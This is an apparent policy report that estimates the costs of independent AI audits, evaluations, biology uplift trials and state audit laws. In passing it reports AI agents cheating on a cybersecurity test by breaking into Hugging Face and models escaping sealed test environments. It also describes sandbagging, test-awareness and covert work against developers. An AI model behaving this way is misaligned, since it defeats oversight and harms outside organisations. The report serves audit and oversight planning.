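FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, offers specialists about $50 to $100 an hour to write test tasks, review them or take the tests. Experts in weapons or network security may charge more. If each task takes 20 hours to write, try out and correct, 50 tasks cost $100,000 at $100 an hour.

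Evaluators also pay people to attempt the tasks, because a model's score means little if nobody knows how hard the tasks are. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, hires professionals for this, records their screens to prevent cheating and pays bonuses for fast, successful work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 286 successful results from about 460 attempts. METR's full collection has 189 tasks, and *Think Fast* (2026) gives human times of 1 to 450 minutes for the public ones. If each attempt takes three hours, which is our assumption, 460 attempts would take 1,380 hours and cost $69,000 to $138,000 at FutureHouse's rates, or $240 to $480 per successful result. This excludes bonuses, recruitment and the time spent watching recordings.

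The cost rises with the length of the tasks. Suppose an auditor wants three successful results for each of 20 tasks that take an expert a full week. At METR's success rate, that requires about 97 attempts and costs $386,000 at $100 an hour (our calculation).

Software can score many tasks, such as whether an agent reached a protected file. Where it can't, experts have to grade the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a mathematics project in which 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. At an assumed ten hours per review and $100 an hour, the grading would cost about $98,000, and the organizers would have to pay that again for each new model. Epoch AI avoided the need for expert grading by requiring proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The model then has more work to do, because a proof can be much longer in Lean.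 One 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines when someone translated it.

The next table estimates the cost of the three kinds of check for a hypothetical evaluation with 50 tasks, each of which takes an expert three hours. The model makes ten attempts per task. Each attempt costs $40, the price of 200 steps with Opus 4.1 and caching. We assume 80 hours of expert reading and grading for each kind of check.

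| Item | Review the logs | Repeat the test | Run a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading and grading | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Software set-up | – | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Model usage, first attempt at each task | – | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Model usage, nine more attempts | – | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Writing the tasks | – | – | $100,000 |
| Human comparison group | – | – | $72,000 |
| **Total** | **$8,000** | **$32,000** | **$204,000** |

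These are direct costs for one evaluation of one model. An auditor's yearly budget and the cost of secure access come on top.

### When the test is a laboratory trial

Written tests may not show whether a model helps people do something dangerous. METR (2026) notes that o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether this kind of knowledge helps beginners. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

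In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on several individual steps. An auditor who had relied on the written test alone might have concluded that the models already helped beginners a great deal.

We estimate that the trial cost between $1.4 million and $2.2 million. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average. We base their pay on *Summer Humanities Fellow*, a 2026 job advertisement from Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. It offers $26.25 an hour and a bonus for what appears to be a similar project. We base staff salaries on the $65,000 to $80,000 a year that Active Site has offered a research associate. The number of staff, the 30 percent for overheads and the cost of materials are our assumptions.

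| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 153 people, 37 sessions of 4 hours | $594,000 |
| Bonuses | 128 people who completed the program, $230–2,400 each | $29,000–307,000 |
| Staff | 10 people for six months, plus 30% | $423,000–520,000 |
| Laboratory and materials | $2,000–5,000 per participant | $306,000–765,000 |

The AI models cost very little by comparison. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost $105 at $75 per million tokens.

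Even at this price, the trial was too small to settle whether AI raised the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. So few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take about 870 participants, and paying them by the hour would alone cost $3.4 million (our calculation).

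The results also become outdated quickly. Two new models came out during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their findings six months after it ended. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an account of the trial published by the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends running such trials every six months. We estimate this would cost $2.7 million to $4.4 million a year. The account describes a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organize a trial, as a bigger obstacle than money. It also says that trials with experts, who might pose a greater danger than beginners, would likely be substantially harder to run.

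### Secret tests and worn-out tests

A public test is free to use, but its answers are often public too. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents looked up the answer to a task online. Epoch AI cut its agents off from the internet and gave them an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Cutting off internet access doesn't help if the answers were already in the model's training data.

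Secret tests avoid that problem only as long as they stay secret. When the model runs on the developer's machines, the tasks pass through them too, so the auditor has to either trust the developer not to keep the tasks or pay for a more secure arrangement. In our invented example, writing the tasks and testing people on them costs $172,000. That is about $17,000 per audit if the auditor can use the tasks in ten audits, but the full $172,000 if the auditor assumes the developer has seen them and discards them after each audit.

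A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave more safely than it would in ordinary use. Auditors can make tests harder to recognize by using realistic environments, but these take time to build. If one convincing company network takes three engineers three months, it would cost about $156,000 at $100 an hour. Ten networks would cost about $1.6 million, compared with at most $31,000 for the 100 attempts in our earlier example.

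Finally, a test becomes less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tracks 68 problems that nobody had solved in August 2026. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, many in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Developers may now train future models on the published solutions. If an auditor had to replace a quarter of our invented test every three months, new tasks and comparison groups would cost about $172,000 a year.

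*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacement costs will rise faster and faster as models improve, because only a few experts can write questions that the best models cannot answer, and training more experts takes years. The paper assumes this acceleration in its mathematical model and does not measure it. Some hard tests are cheap to assemble. For one by Epoch AI, a mathematician chose from 652 unsolved problems that he had already catalogued, and volunteers and researchers had already translated most of the chosen problems into Lean. Such a collection rarely exists for tests of dangerous abilities, so the auditor would have to pay experts to write most of the replacement questions.

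## What do staff and access add to the cost of auditing a whole developer?

We estimate that a yearly audit of one large developer costs about $0.8 million at the first AI Assurance Level and $3.2 million at the second. Both figures include the developer's own expenses but exclude the cost of any delay to a release. Staff time accounts for about three quarters of each.

An audit of a whole developer covers its chips, security and decision-making as well as its models. Besides the model that customers use, a developer has unreleased research models, versions made for particular clients, and internal tools with more permissions than any public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who correctly assesses the best-known model can still misjudge the company. A model can also become more dangerous when someone loosens a filter or connects it to a new tool.

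### What the auditor sees at each level

The table summarizes the four levels. The last column gives the authors' own guesses, which they describe as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the developer says about itself | $300,000–600,000 |
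| AAL-2 | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, compute records and some of the model's inner workings | That the samples are representative and the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | All models, training data and decisions, for several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
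| AAL-4 | The same, plus the hardware, with several independently chosen teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit takes between a few weeks and a few months. The auditors run their own tests, try to get around the model's protections, read what the developer gives them and interview a few key employees. They can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but will probably miss one that takes skill to draw out.

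Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible, and it showed METR both the full and redacted drafts of its report. This kind of review needs little computation but requires people who can spot a weak argument. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI research and development and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support them. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and how it framed the questions.

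At AAL-2, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence. They repeat some of the developer's evaluations and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and verify most or all of the developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. An audit at this level should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not well-hidden fraud or an undisclosed training run. The auditors see records of how the developer allocated its compute, but Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take claims about compute largely on trust. The compute checks priced in earlier sections would therefore cost extra.

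The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. AAL-3 requires continuous monitoring and the authority to examine anything. AAL-4 also requires unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and dismantling sample chips to look for tampering.

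Several million dollars a year looks too low for AAL-4. We estimated earlier that the parts for network taps in one data center with 200,000 chips would cost $12 million to $16 million a year. An AAL-4 audit might use different equipment, but it would have to cover every large data center the developer uses.

### Few auditors, and high salaries

An audit team needs experts in AI evaluation, safety, information security and corporate governance. Some tests also require biologists or weapons specialists. No small organization employs all of these experts, so a lead auditor would have to hire subcontractors and take responsibility for their work.

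Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of the most advanced AI. They counted 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception. METR's website now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy staff. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that plans some pilot audits, started with a team of about seven.

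Rules that protect independence further shrink the pool of qualified auditors. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who directly holds shares in a company from leading its audit. They favor a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. If the waiting period would leave too few experts, they suggest giving recent employees narrow technical tasks under supervision. They also propose training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the necessary skills.

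Auditors compete with AI companies for the same people. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a 2026 job advertisement, offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and more for exceptional candidates. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies but does not mention shares, which can be a large part of pay at those companies. Salaries seem to have risen quickly. In METR's 2024 tax filing, the best-paid member of the technical staff earned about $268,000, including pay from a related organization. That is near the bottom of the range METR offers now.

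The filing, published in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, also shows that METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, half of it on salaries. It took in $13.6 million, almost all from donations, and reported no income from fees. METR also has significant free use of AI companies' models, so its spending understates the full economic cost of its work. AI companies have offered AVERI free use as well.

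Known fees are rare because evaluators usually work under confidential contracts. We therefore calculate a day rate from salaries:

day rate = salary × overhead factor / working days per year

A salary of $350,000, an overhead factor of 1.5 and 220 working days give a rate of about $2,400 a day. The overhead factor covers benefits, management, office space and time between audits. It is between the 1.3 we used for the laboratory trial and the 2.0 implied by METR's accounts, which also include costs, such as research, that an audit client might not pay for. The rate ranges from about $1,500 a day, with a $250,000 salary and a factor of 1.3, to about $4,100, with a $450,000 salary and a factor of 2.0. These rates exclude the profit a commercial firm would add.

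### The price of access

Developers will share secrets only with an auditor that can keep them, so an auditor has to spend money on security before any audit begins. METR (2026), for example, says it checks new employees' backgrounds and has them practice responding to sensitive questions. Only the people working on an evaluation can see the unreleased model's answers, and everyone refers to the model by a code name. METR also controls which devices and programs its staff can use, and tests its security at least once a year.

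METR does not publish the cost of these measures. If they take up the equivalent of one employee's time, they cost about $500,000 a year, or $50,000 per audit for an organization that does ten audits a year. An auditor with only two clients would have to charge each of them $250,000 (our calculation).

Auditors who need deeper access may have to work on the developer's computers in a secure room at its offices. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried another approach, using software that keeps the model secret from the auditor and the test questions secret from the developer. So far it has worked only with small models that are not in commercial use.

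The developer's engineers also have to find records, explain how systems work and fix whatever stops the tests from running. We assume that a day of their time costs $3,600, 50% more than an auditor's, because many of them also receive shares. Some developers want an employee to watch the auditors work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. At that rate, one full-time observer would cost about $790,000 a year (our calculation).

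Reuters also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but keep scarce experts from splitting their year between companies. A firm with six specialists in biological weapons, for example, might have to assign three to each of two clients, even if neither client needed them for more than a few weeks.

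Auditors lose time when access is poor. Brundage and colleagues list faults that appear only after hours of testing, tight limits on how often an auditor can query the model, and updates during the audit that make earlier results useless. A fault that delays a team of five by a week wastes $60,000 of staff time, three times the cost of the model usage in our example of a repeated evaluation (our calculation).

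Some employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. If employees say less in interviews, auditors have to spend more time on documents and tests.

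### Keeping dangerous tests contained

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's models also got out of test environments that should have been sealed and entered outside organizations' systems. An independent auditor who runs similar tests now has to show that its own environment is secure. This security problem is greatest in the most informative tests, because auditors often need to switch off a model's protections to see the worst it could do.

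We have found no published price for this extra containment. Suppose security engineers spend 40 days building an isolated network and having someone else check it for gaps. The tests then run around the clock for ten days, with one person on duty in each of three shifts. That is 70 days of work, or $168,000, more than five times the highest price we calculated for running 100 simulated network attacks. An auditor who can reuse an existing environment might need only 20 days, or $48,000.

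These sums do not cover the cost of an accident. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face incident, and METR later investigated Anthropic's. If five people spend three weeks on such an investigation, their time costs $180,000 (our calculation). Claims for damages could be far higher. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have much less money than developers, will refuse to audit the riskiest systems if they face liability out of proportion to their fees.

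### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have worked at Anthropic since October. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic withholds customer data, conversations with its lawyers and, in general, the design of its models, because METR's staff may also work for other developers.

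Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove details that fall into narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may tell the public if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. METR has to keep the team's work secret from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. OpenAI gives the evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

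One of OpenAI's terms could add a lot of work. Apollo may publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so, but it still has to find other evidence or leave the finding out. An hour-long interview might then lead to days of searching logs.

At our day rate, six people cost about $3.2 million a year, or just over $1 million for four months. These amounts are close to Brundage and colleagues' guesses for AAL-3 and AAL-2, respectively, although neither arrangement meets all the conditions of its level. Six people would also be about a quarter of METR's listed technical staff, or between 30 and 40 percent of Apollo's staff as of January 2026 (our calculation).

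The teams may still be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomes the arrangement as a rare example of voluntary oversight. Both views can be right, since a small team can make important discoveries without being able to vouch for the whole company. A team of 20 would cost about $10.5 million a year, though 20 suitable people might be hard to find.

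### An estimate for one developer

We estimate the cost of one yearly audit as follows:

total = auditor days × auditor day rate + developer days × developer day rate + evaluations + security

Each item depends on assumptions:

- **Auditor days.** At AAL-1, five people work for six weeks, or 150 days in total. At AAL-2, six people work for four months, or 440 days, and spend another 60 days monitoring changes during the rest of the year.
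- **Developer days.** The developer's staff spend 0.4 days for each auditor day at AAL-1. At AAL-2 they spend 0.6, because there are more interviews and more records to find.
- **Evaluations.** At AAL-1, the auditor runs four tests that it already owns. Each costs $20,000 in model usage and $17,000 for a tenth of the cost of creating it. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats five of the developer's tests at $24,000 each and creates a new one for $196,000. These amounts come from our example in the previous section, without the expert reading time, which is already part of the auditor days.
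- **Auditor's security.** The auditor spends $500,000 a year on security and divides it among ten audits at AAL-1 or five at AAL-2.
- **Containment.** Isolating and watching risky tests takes 20 days at AAL-1 and 70 days at AAL-2.
- **Secure access.** AAL-2 requires a $500,000 secure room, which lasts five years, and $50,000 a year for vetting and computers.

| Item | Who bears it | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
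|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor days at $2,400 | Verifier | $360,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Evaluations | Verifier | $150,000 | $470,000 |
| Auditor's security | Verifier | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Containment | Verifier | $48,000 | $168,000 |
| Developer days at $3,600 | Developer | $216,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Secure access | Developer | – | $150,000 |
| **Total** | | **$824,000** | **$3,168,000** |

The verifier's share is $608,000 at AAL-1 and $1.94 million at AAL-2. The first figure is just above the range that Brundage and colleagues give, and the second fits their "$1 million or more", which has no upper limit. They do not say whether their figures include the developer's costs. If they do not, those costs would add about a third at AAL-1 and almost two thirds at AAL-2, by our estimate.

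An AAL-1 audit covers one system at one moment. A developer that releases four major models a year would need four such audits, which would cost $3.3 million in total, slightly more than one AAL-2 audit. The auditor could reduce that cost by reusing its preparations, but it would still learn much less about the company than it would from an AAL-2 audit.

The next table shows how the AAL-2 total changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

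| Assumption | Range | AAL-2 total |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor days, with developer days in proportion | 250–1,320 | $2.0–6.9 million |
| Auditor day rate | $1,500–4,100 | $2.7–4.1 million |
| Developer days per auditor day | 0.2–1.0 | $2.4–3.9 million |
| New tests created for the audit | 0–5 | $3.0–4.0 million |
| Security, containment and secure access | Half to double | $3.0–3.6 million |

The number of auditor days matters most, because each one also takes up the developer's time. The upper limit of 1,320 days equals six people working for a full year, as METR's team at Anthropic might. The day rate matters second most, and it could rise further if several governments made audits compulsory at once, since auditors would all be trying to hire from the same few hundred people.

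Delaying a model's release could cost more than everything in the table combined. At the invented $5 million a week from our first example, a one-week delay would raise the total to $8.2 million, and a delay of less than three days would cost as much as the verifier's entire share. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep audits short. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often only days, much less than the months it takes to certify an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Evaluators who already work inside the company can start during training, which should reduce the delay even if it adds auditor days.

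### Letting AI do the reading

AI tools could save auditors a lot of reading, as they did with the test logs in the previous section. They could save even more for a six-person team with access to a company's internal documents, because that team has more to read.

If half of the 500 auditor days at AAL-2 go into reading, and tools do 80 percent of that reading, the verifier saves 200 days, or $480,000. It still has to measure how often the tools miss problems, for example by planting problems in the documents and counting how many the tools find. A tool that misses 10 percent of problems has about a 5 percent chance of finding all of 29 planted ones. To show with similar confidence that a tool misses no more than 1 percent, the verifier has to plant 299 problems, and the tool has to find them all.

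If each realistic problem takes two hours to prepare, preparing 29 costs about $17,000 and preparing 299 costs about $179,000. That leaves a net saving of between $300,000 and $460,000, or roughly 10 to 15 percent of the total cost of the audit (our calculation). The auditor would need to repeat the check whenever it changed the tool or used it on a different kind of document. It would also need to plant problems that resemble what a dishonest developer would hide, and nobody knows in advance what that would be.

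The auditor must also choose whose model to use. A developer may refuse to let a rival's model read its confidential documents, but using the developer's own model means relying on the product being audited. An openly available model running in the secure room would avoid both problems, though it might be less capable. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors will eventually have to guard against AI systems that try to undermine audits.

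AI tools could benefit the developer as much as the auditor. If they halved the 300 days the developer's staff spend on an AAL-2 audit, the developer would save $540,000. But the auditor would then have to make sure the developer's tools had not left out inconvenient records.

Brundage and colleagues think that automation and the reuse of equipment could lower the cost of audits, but that auditors may spend the savings on more computation as the risks grow. We think auditors are likely to use up the savings at AAL-2, where a team of six can examine only a sample of what the developer does. A verifier that saved 200 days of reading could easily use the time for more interviews and tests, which would improve the audit but leave its price roughly the same.

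### Who pays the auditor

If the developer pays the auditor's fee, the government or the donor saves $1.94 million on our AAL-2 audit, but the auditor then depends on the company it is judging. Brundage and colleagues point out that setting a fixed fee regardless of the findings is not enough, because the auditor may still hope to be hired again. At AAL-3 they would not allow the developer to pay at all.

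Financial auditors often have to take extra precautions when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. By our calculation, an AI auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below 15 percent, and ten to stay at 10 percent. There may not be that many developers of the most advanced models willing to hire the same firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also do other kinds of work, or that the limit might have to be higher for AI.

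Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to provide embedded evaluators, and has discussed having nonprofits use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, but several evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's general approach. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarized the policy, OpenAI either pays assessors or subsidizes their use of computation, and does not tie payment to the results.

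METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of those that build the most advanced models. This makes it more independent, but it means donors must pay for work that benefits some of the richest companies in the world. METR's entire spending in 2024 would have covered the verifier's share of about four AAL-2 audits. METR does accept free model usage, which would be worth about $200,000 in our AAL-2 example, a tenth of the verifier's costs. An auditor could pay for that usage itself, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

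Other possible payers include insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry body that collects a levy from all developers. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate findings, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. With a levy, a developer would no longer pay its auditor directly. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work. None of these models would give the auditor much independence if the developer could still decide what the auditor sees and whether to rehire it the next year.

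## What do governments spend on AI checks, and what do they expect audits to cost?

Illinois is the first American state to require developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor. We estimate that each audit will cost about $626,000, a small expense for the companies the law covers. California's official estimates cover the state's own costs but not auditors' fees. Governments also test models themselves, but with small teams.

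### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI has a budget of $11.0 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million and to cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

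With the extra money, CAISI would test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, study Chinese models, track AI progress and promote the use of American AI abroad, so only part of the budget would go to checking frontier models. The full $11.0 million is only about a third more than METR spent in 2024. By our calculation, it would cover the verifier's share of the cost of five of the AAL-2 audits we priced earlier, and $28.0 million would cover 14.

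Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before their release. It also does its own research and has more than £15 million for research grants, but that figure doesn't show what its tests cost.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An AAL-2 audit takes about 500 auditor days. Forty people each working 220 days a year could complete 17 such audits a year if they did nothing else, or eight if other enforcement work took half their time (our calculation).

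Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two units that deal with regulation and with the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, for a total of about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy group Pour Demain considers the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The group recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. At an assumed $150,000 per person, including overheads, 160 people would cost $24 million a year, slightly less than the American request for CAISI.

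### Which laws require an audit

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their own models but not to get a yearly audit from an outside firm. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act are similar. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. But the developers decide how much outside checking to arrange, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison of the state laws by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

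| State law | Start date | Who has to comply | Independent audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Transparency in Frontier AI Act | January 2026 | AI developers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | AI developers | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 for audits | AI developers | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 | By January 2028 | A state agency and the organizations it approves | No |
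| California AB 1405 | By January 2029 | A state agency and AI auditors | No |

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it goes significantly further than the California and New York laws because it requires an audit. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

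The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins's list of what the report must contain doesn't include new tests of the model or a recalculation of its training compute. An Illinois audit therefore mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety practices. It would also miss a developer that understates its compute to stay below the threshold, because that developer doesn't have to hire an auditor.

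California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed in September 2026, regulate those who check AI systems. Under SB 813, a state agency will set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" with expertise in the risks of AI models. Under AB 1405, anyone who conducts an AI audit needed to comply with state law will have to register. These audits cover a company's internal controls. Anthropic supported SB 813 because the approved organizations would be able to assess the models themselves.

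Developers might pay for audits even if no law requires them. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed SB 813 partly because it expected the bill's standards to influence lawsuits. A developer that skipped a voluntary audit might then find it harder to convince a court that it had been careful.

### What California's estimates cover

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The estimate came from the agency that would run the register, and it covers the website, staff, maintenance, complaints about auditors and management of the fund that receives their fees. The upper figure is close to CAISI's entire budget.

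The committee's job was to estimate the bill's cost to the state, so it did not estimate the price of an audit. Companies could still end up paying for the register, because the law allows the agency to charge auditors registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and auditors could pass those fees on. If 20 auditors shared the full cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which would add $25,000 to $50,000 to the price of each audit if the auditor did ten a year. With 200 auditors, the fee would be a tenth as much (our calculation).

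The estimate is also out of date. It covers the July 2025 version of the bill, which would have started the register in 2027. In August 2026, legislators moved the start to 2029, banned unregistered auditors from doing the work and added standards for those who register. The official analysis of the amended bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), repeats the old estimate.

The estimates for SB 813 are even less useful because they are based on provisions that the enacted law doesn't contain. An Assembly committee expected costs in the tens of millions of dollars, mainly for expert contracts, staff and office space, for a version that would have created a new state commission. Legislators removed the commission in late August 2026. A Senate committee had warned of extra court costs, at about $10,500 in staff time per court day, for an even earlier version under which courts would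 have presumed that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care. The final analysis in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) still includes both estimates. The law that passed will probably cost much less.

We found no official cost estimate for Illinois. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which covers the bill's progress through May 30, 2026, lists no fiscal note, the formal estimate of what a bill would cost the state. There was little time to prepare one, since the first floor amendment dates from May 11 and both houses had passed the bill by May 29.

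Illinois will charge the covered developers fees to recover its administrative costs. If the state needed ten employees at $150,000 a year each, and six developers split the bill equally, each developer would pay $250,000 a year on top of the cost of its audit (our calculation).

### What an Illinois audit might cost

Our estimate of $626,000 starts from the AAL-1 audit in the previous section but leaves out the model tests and the secure environment needed to run them.

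| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor days | 150 days at $2,400 | $360,000 |
| Auditor's security | One tenth of $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Developer days | 60 days at $3,600 | $216,000 |
| **Total** | | **$626,000** |

The developer pays the full cost of the audit. The law allows this as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings and neither the developer nor the auditor has a financial interest in the other.

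Security rules could raise the price of an audit. A developer may bar auditors from copying documents or taking notes, and may require them to work at its offices. If these rules made the work take 25% longer, the extra days would cost $144,000 (our calculation).

The law also allows a much more thorough audit, since the auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job. An AAL-2 audit would cost $3.2 million. Because developers choose the auditor, competition may push them toward the cheaper kind, and the penalties would do little to counter this. The fine can be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer can't easily hide a skipped audit, since it has to publish the results, and the maximum fine is more than the cost of our basic audit. But the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a third of the price of an AAL-2 audit.

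Finding auditors may be harder than paying them. Illinois requires auditors to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects this to rule out many financial auditors and compliance consultants, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or enough independence. To conduct these audits, METR would have to change its policy of taking no money from AI companies or find donors to pay for the work.

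The work is modest, however. If six developers qualify, their basic audits would take 900 auditor days a year, or about four people working full-time. Audits at AAL-2 would take about 14 people (our calculation). A single new firm could do the basic audits, but developers would then have no alternative if it had a conflict of interest or raised its prices.

Developers might not need a separate Illinois audit if they comply with a federal standard, which the state can accept if it considers the standard substantially equivalent to its own. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a federal review of new frontier models, but that review is voluntary.

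The first actual prices should emerge around 2028, but the public may not see them because the audit report does not have to include the fee.

### Are hundreds of thousands of dollars a lot?

Commenters disagreed about the cost of audits when the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for comments on AI accountability. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group said audits cost little compared with developing an AI system, and even less compared with the technology's impact. Protofect said prices vary widely with the size of the company, the complexity of its data and how much its product depends on AI.

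The Chamber's figure looks about right for a basic audit, since our Illinois estimate is also in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Whether that is a lot depends on the company's revenue, so the table shows the price of a $500,000 audit and a $3.2 million AAL-2 audit as percentages of the yearly revenue of four hypothetical companies. We calculated all the percentages.

| Yearly revenue | $500,000 audit | $3.2 million audit |
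|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10% | 64% |
| $50 million | 1% | 6.4% |
| $500 million (Illinois threshold) | 0.1% | 0.64% |
| $20 billion | 0.0025% | 0.016% |

Audits would also add little to development costs. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, so computation alone would cost roughly $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. A $500,000 audit would add about 0.4 percent, and an AAL-2 audit about 2.3 percent (our calculation). The Certification Working Group is therefore right about every developer that the Illinois audit duty covers, at least if the audit does not delay a release.

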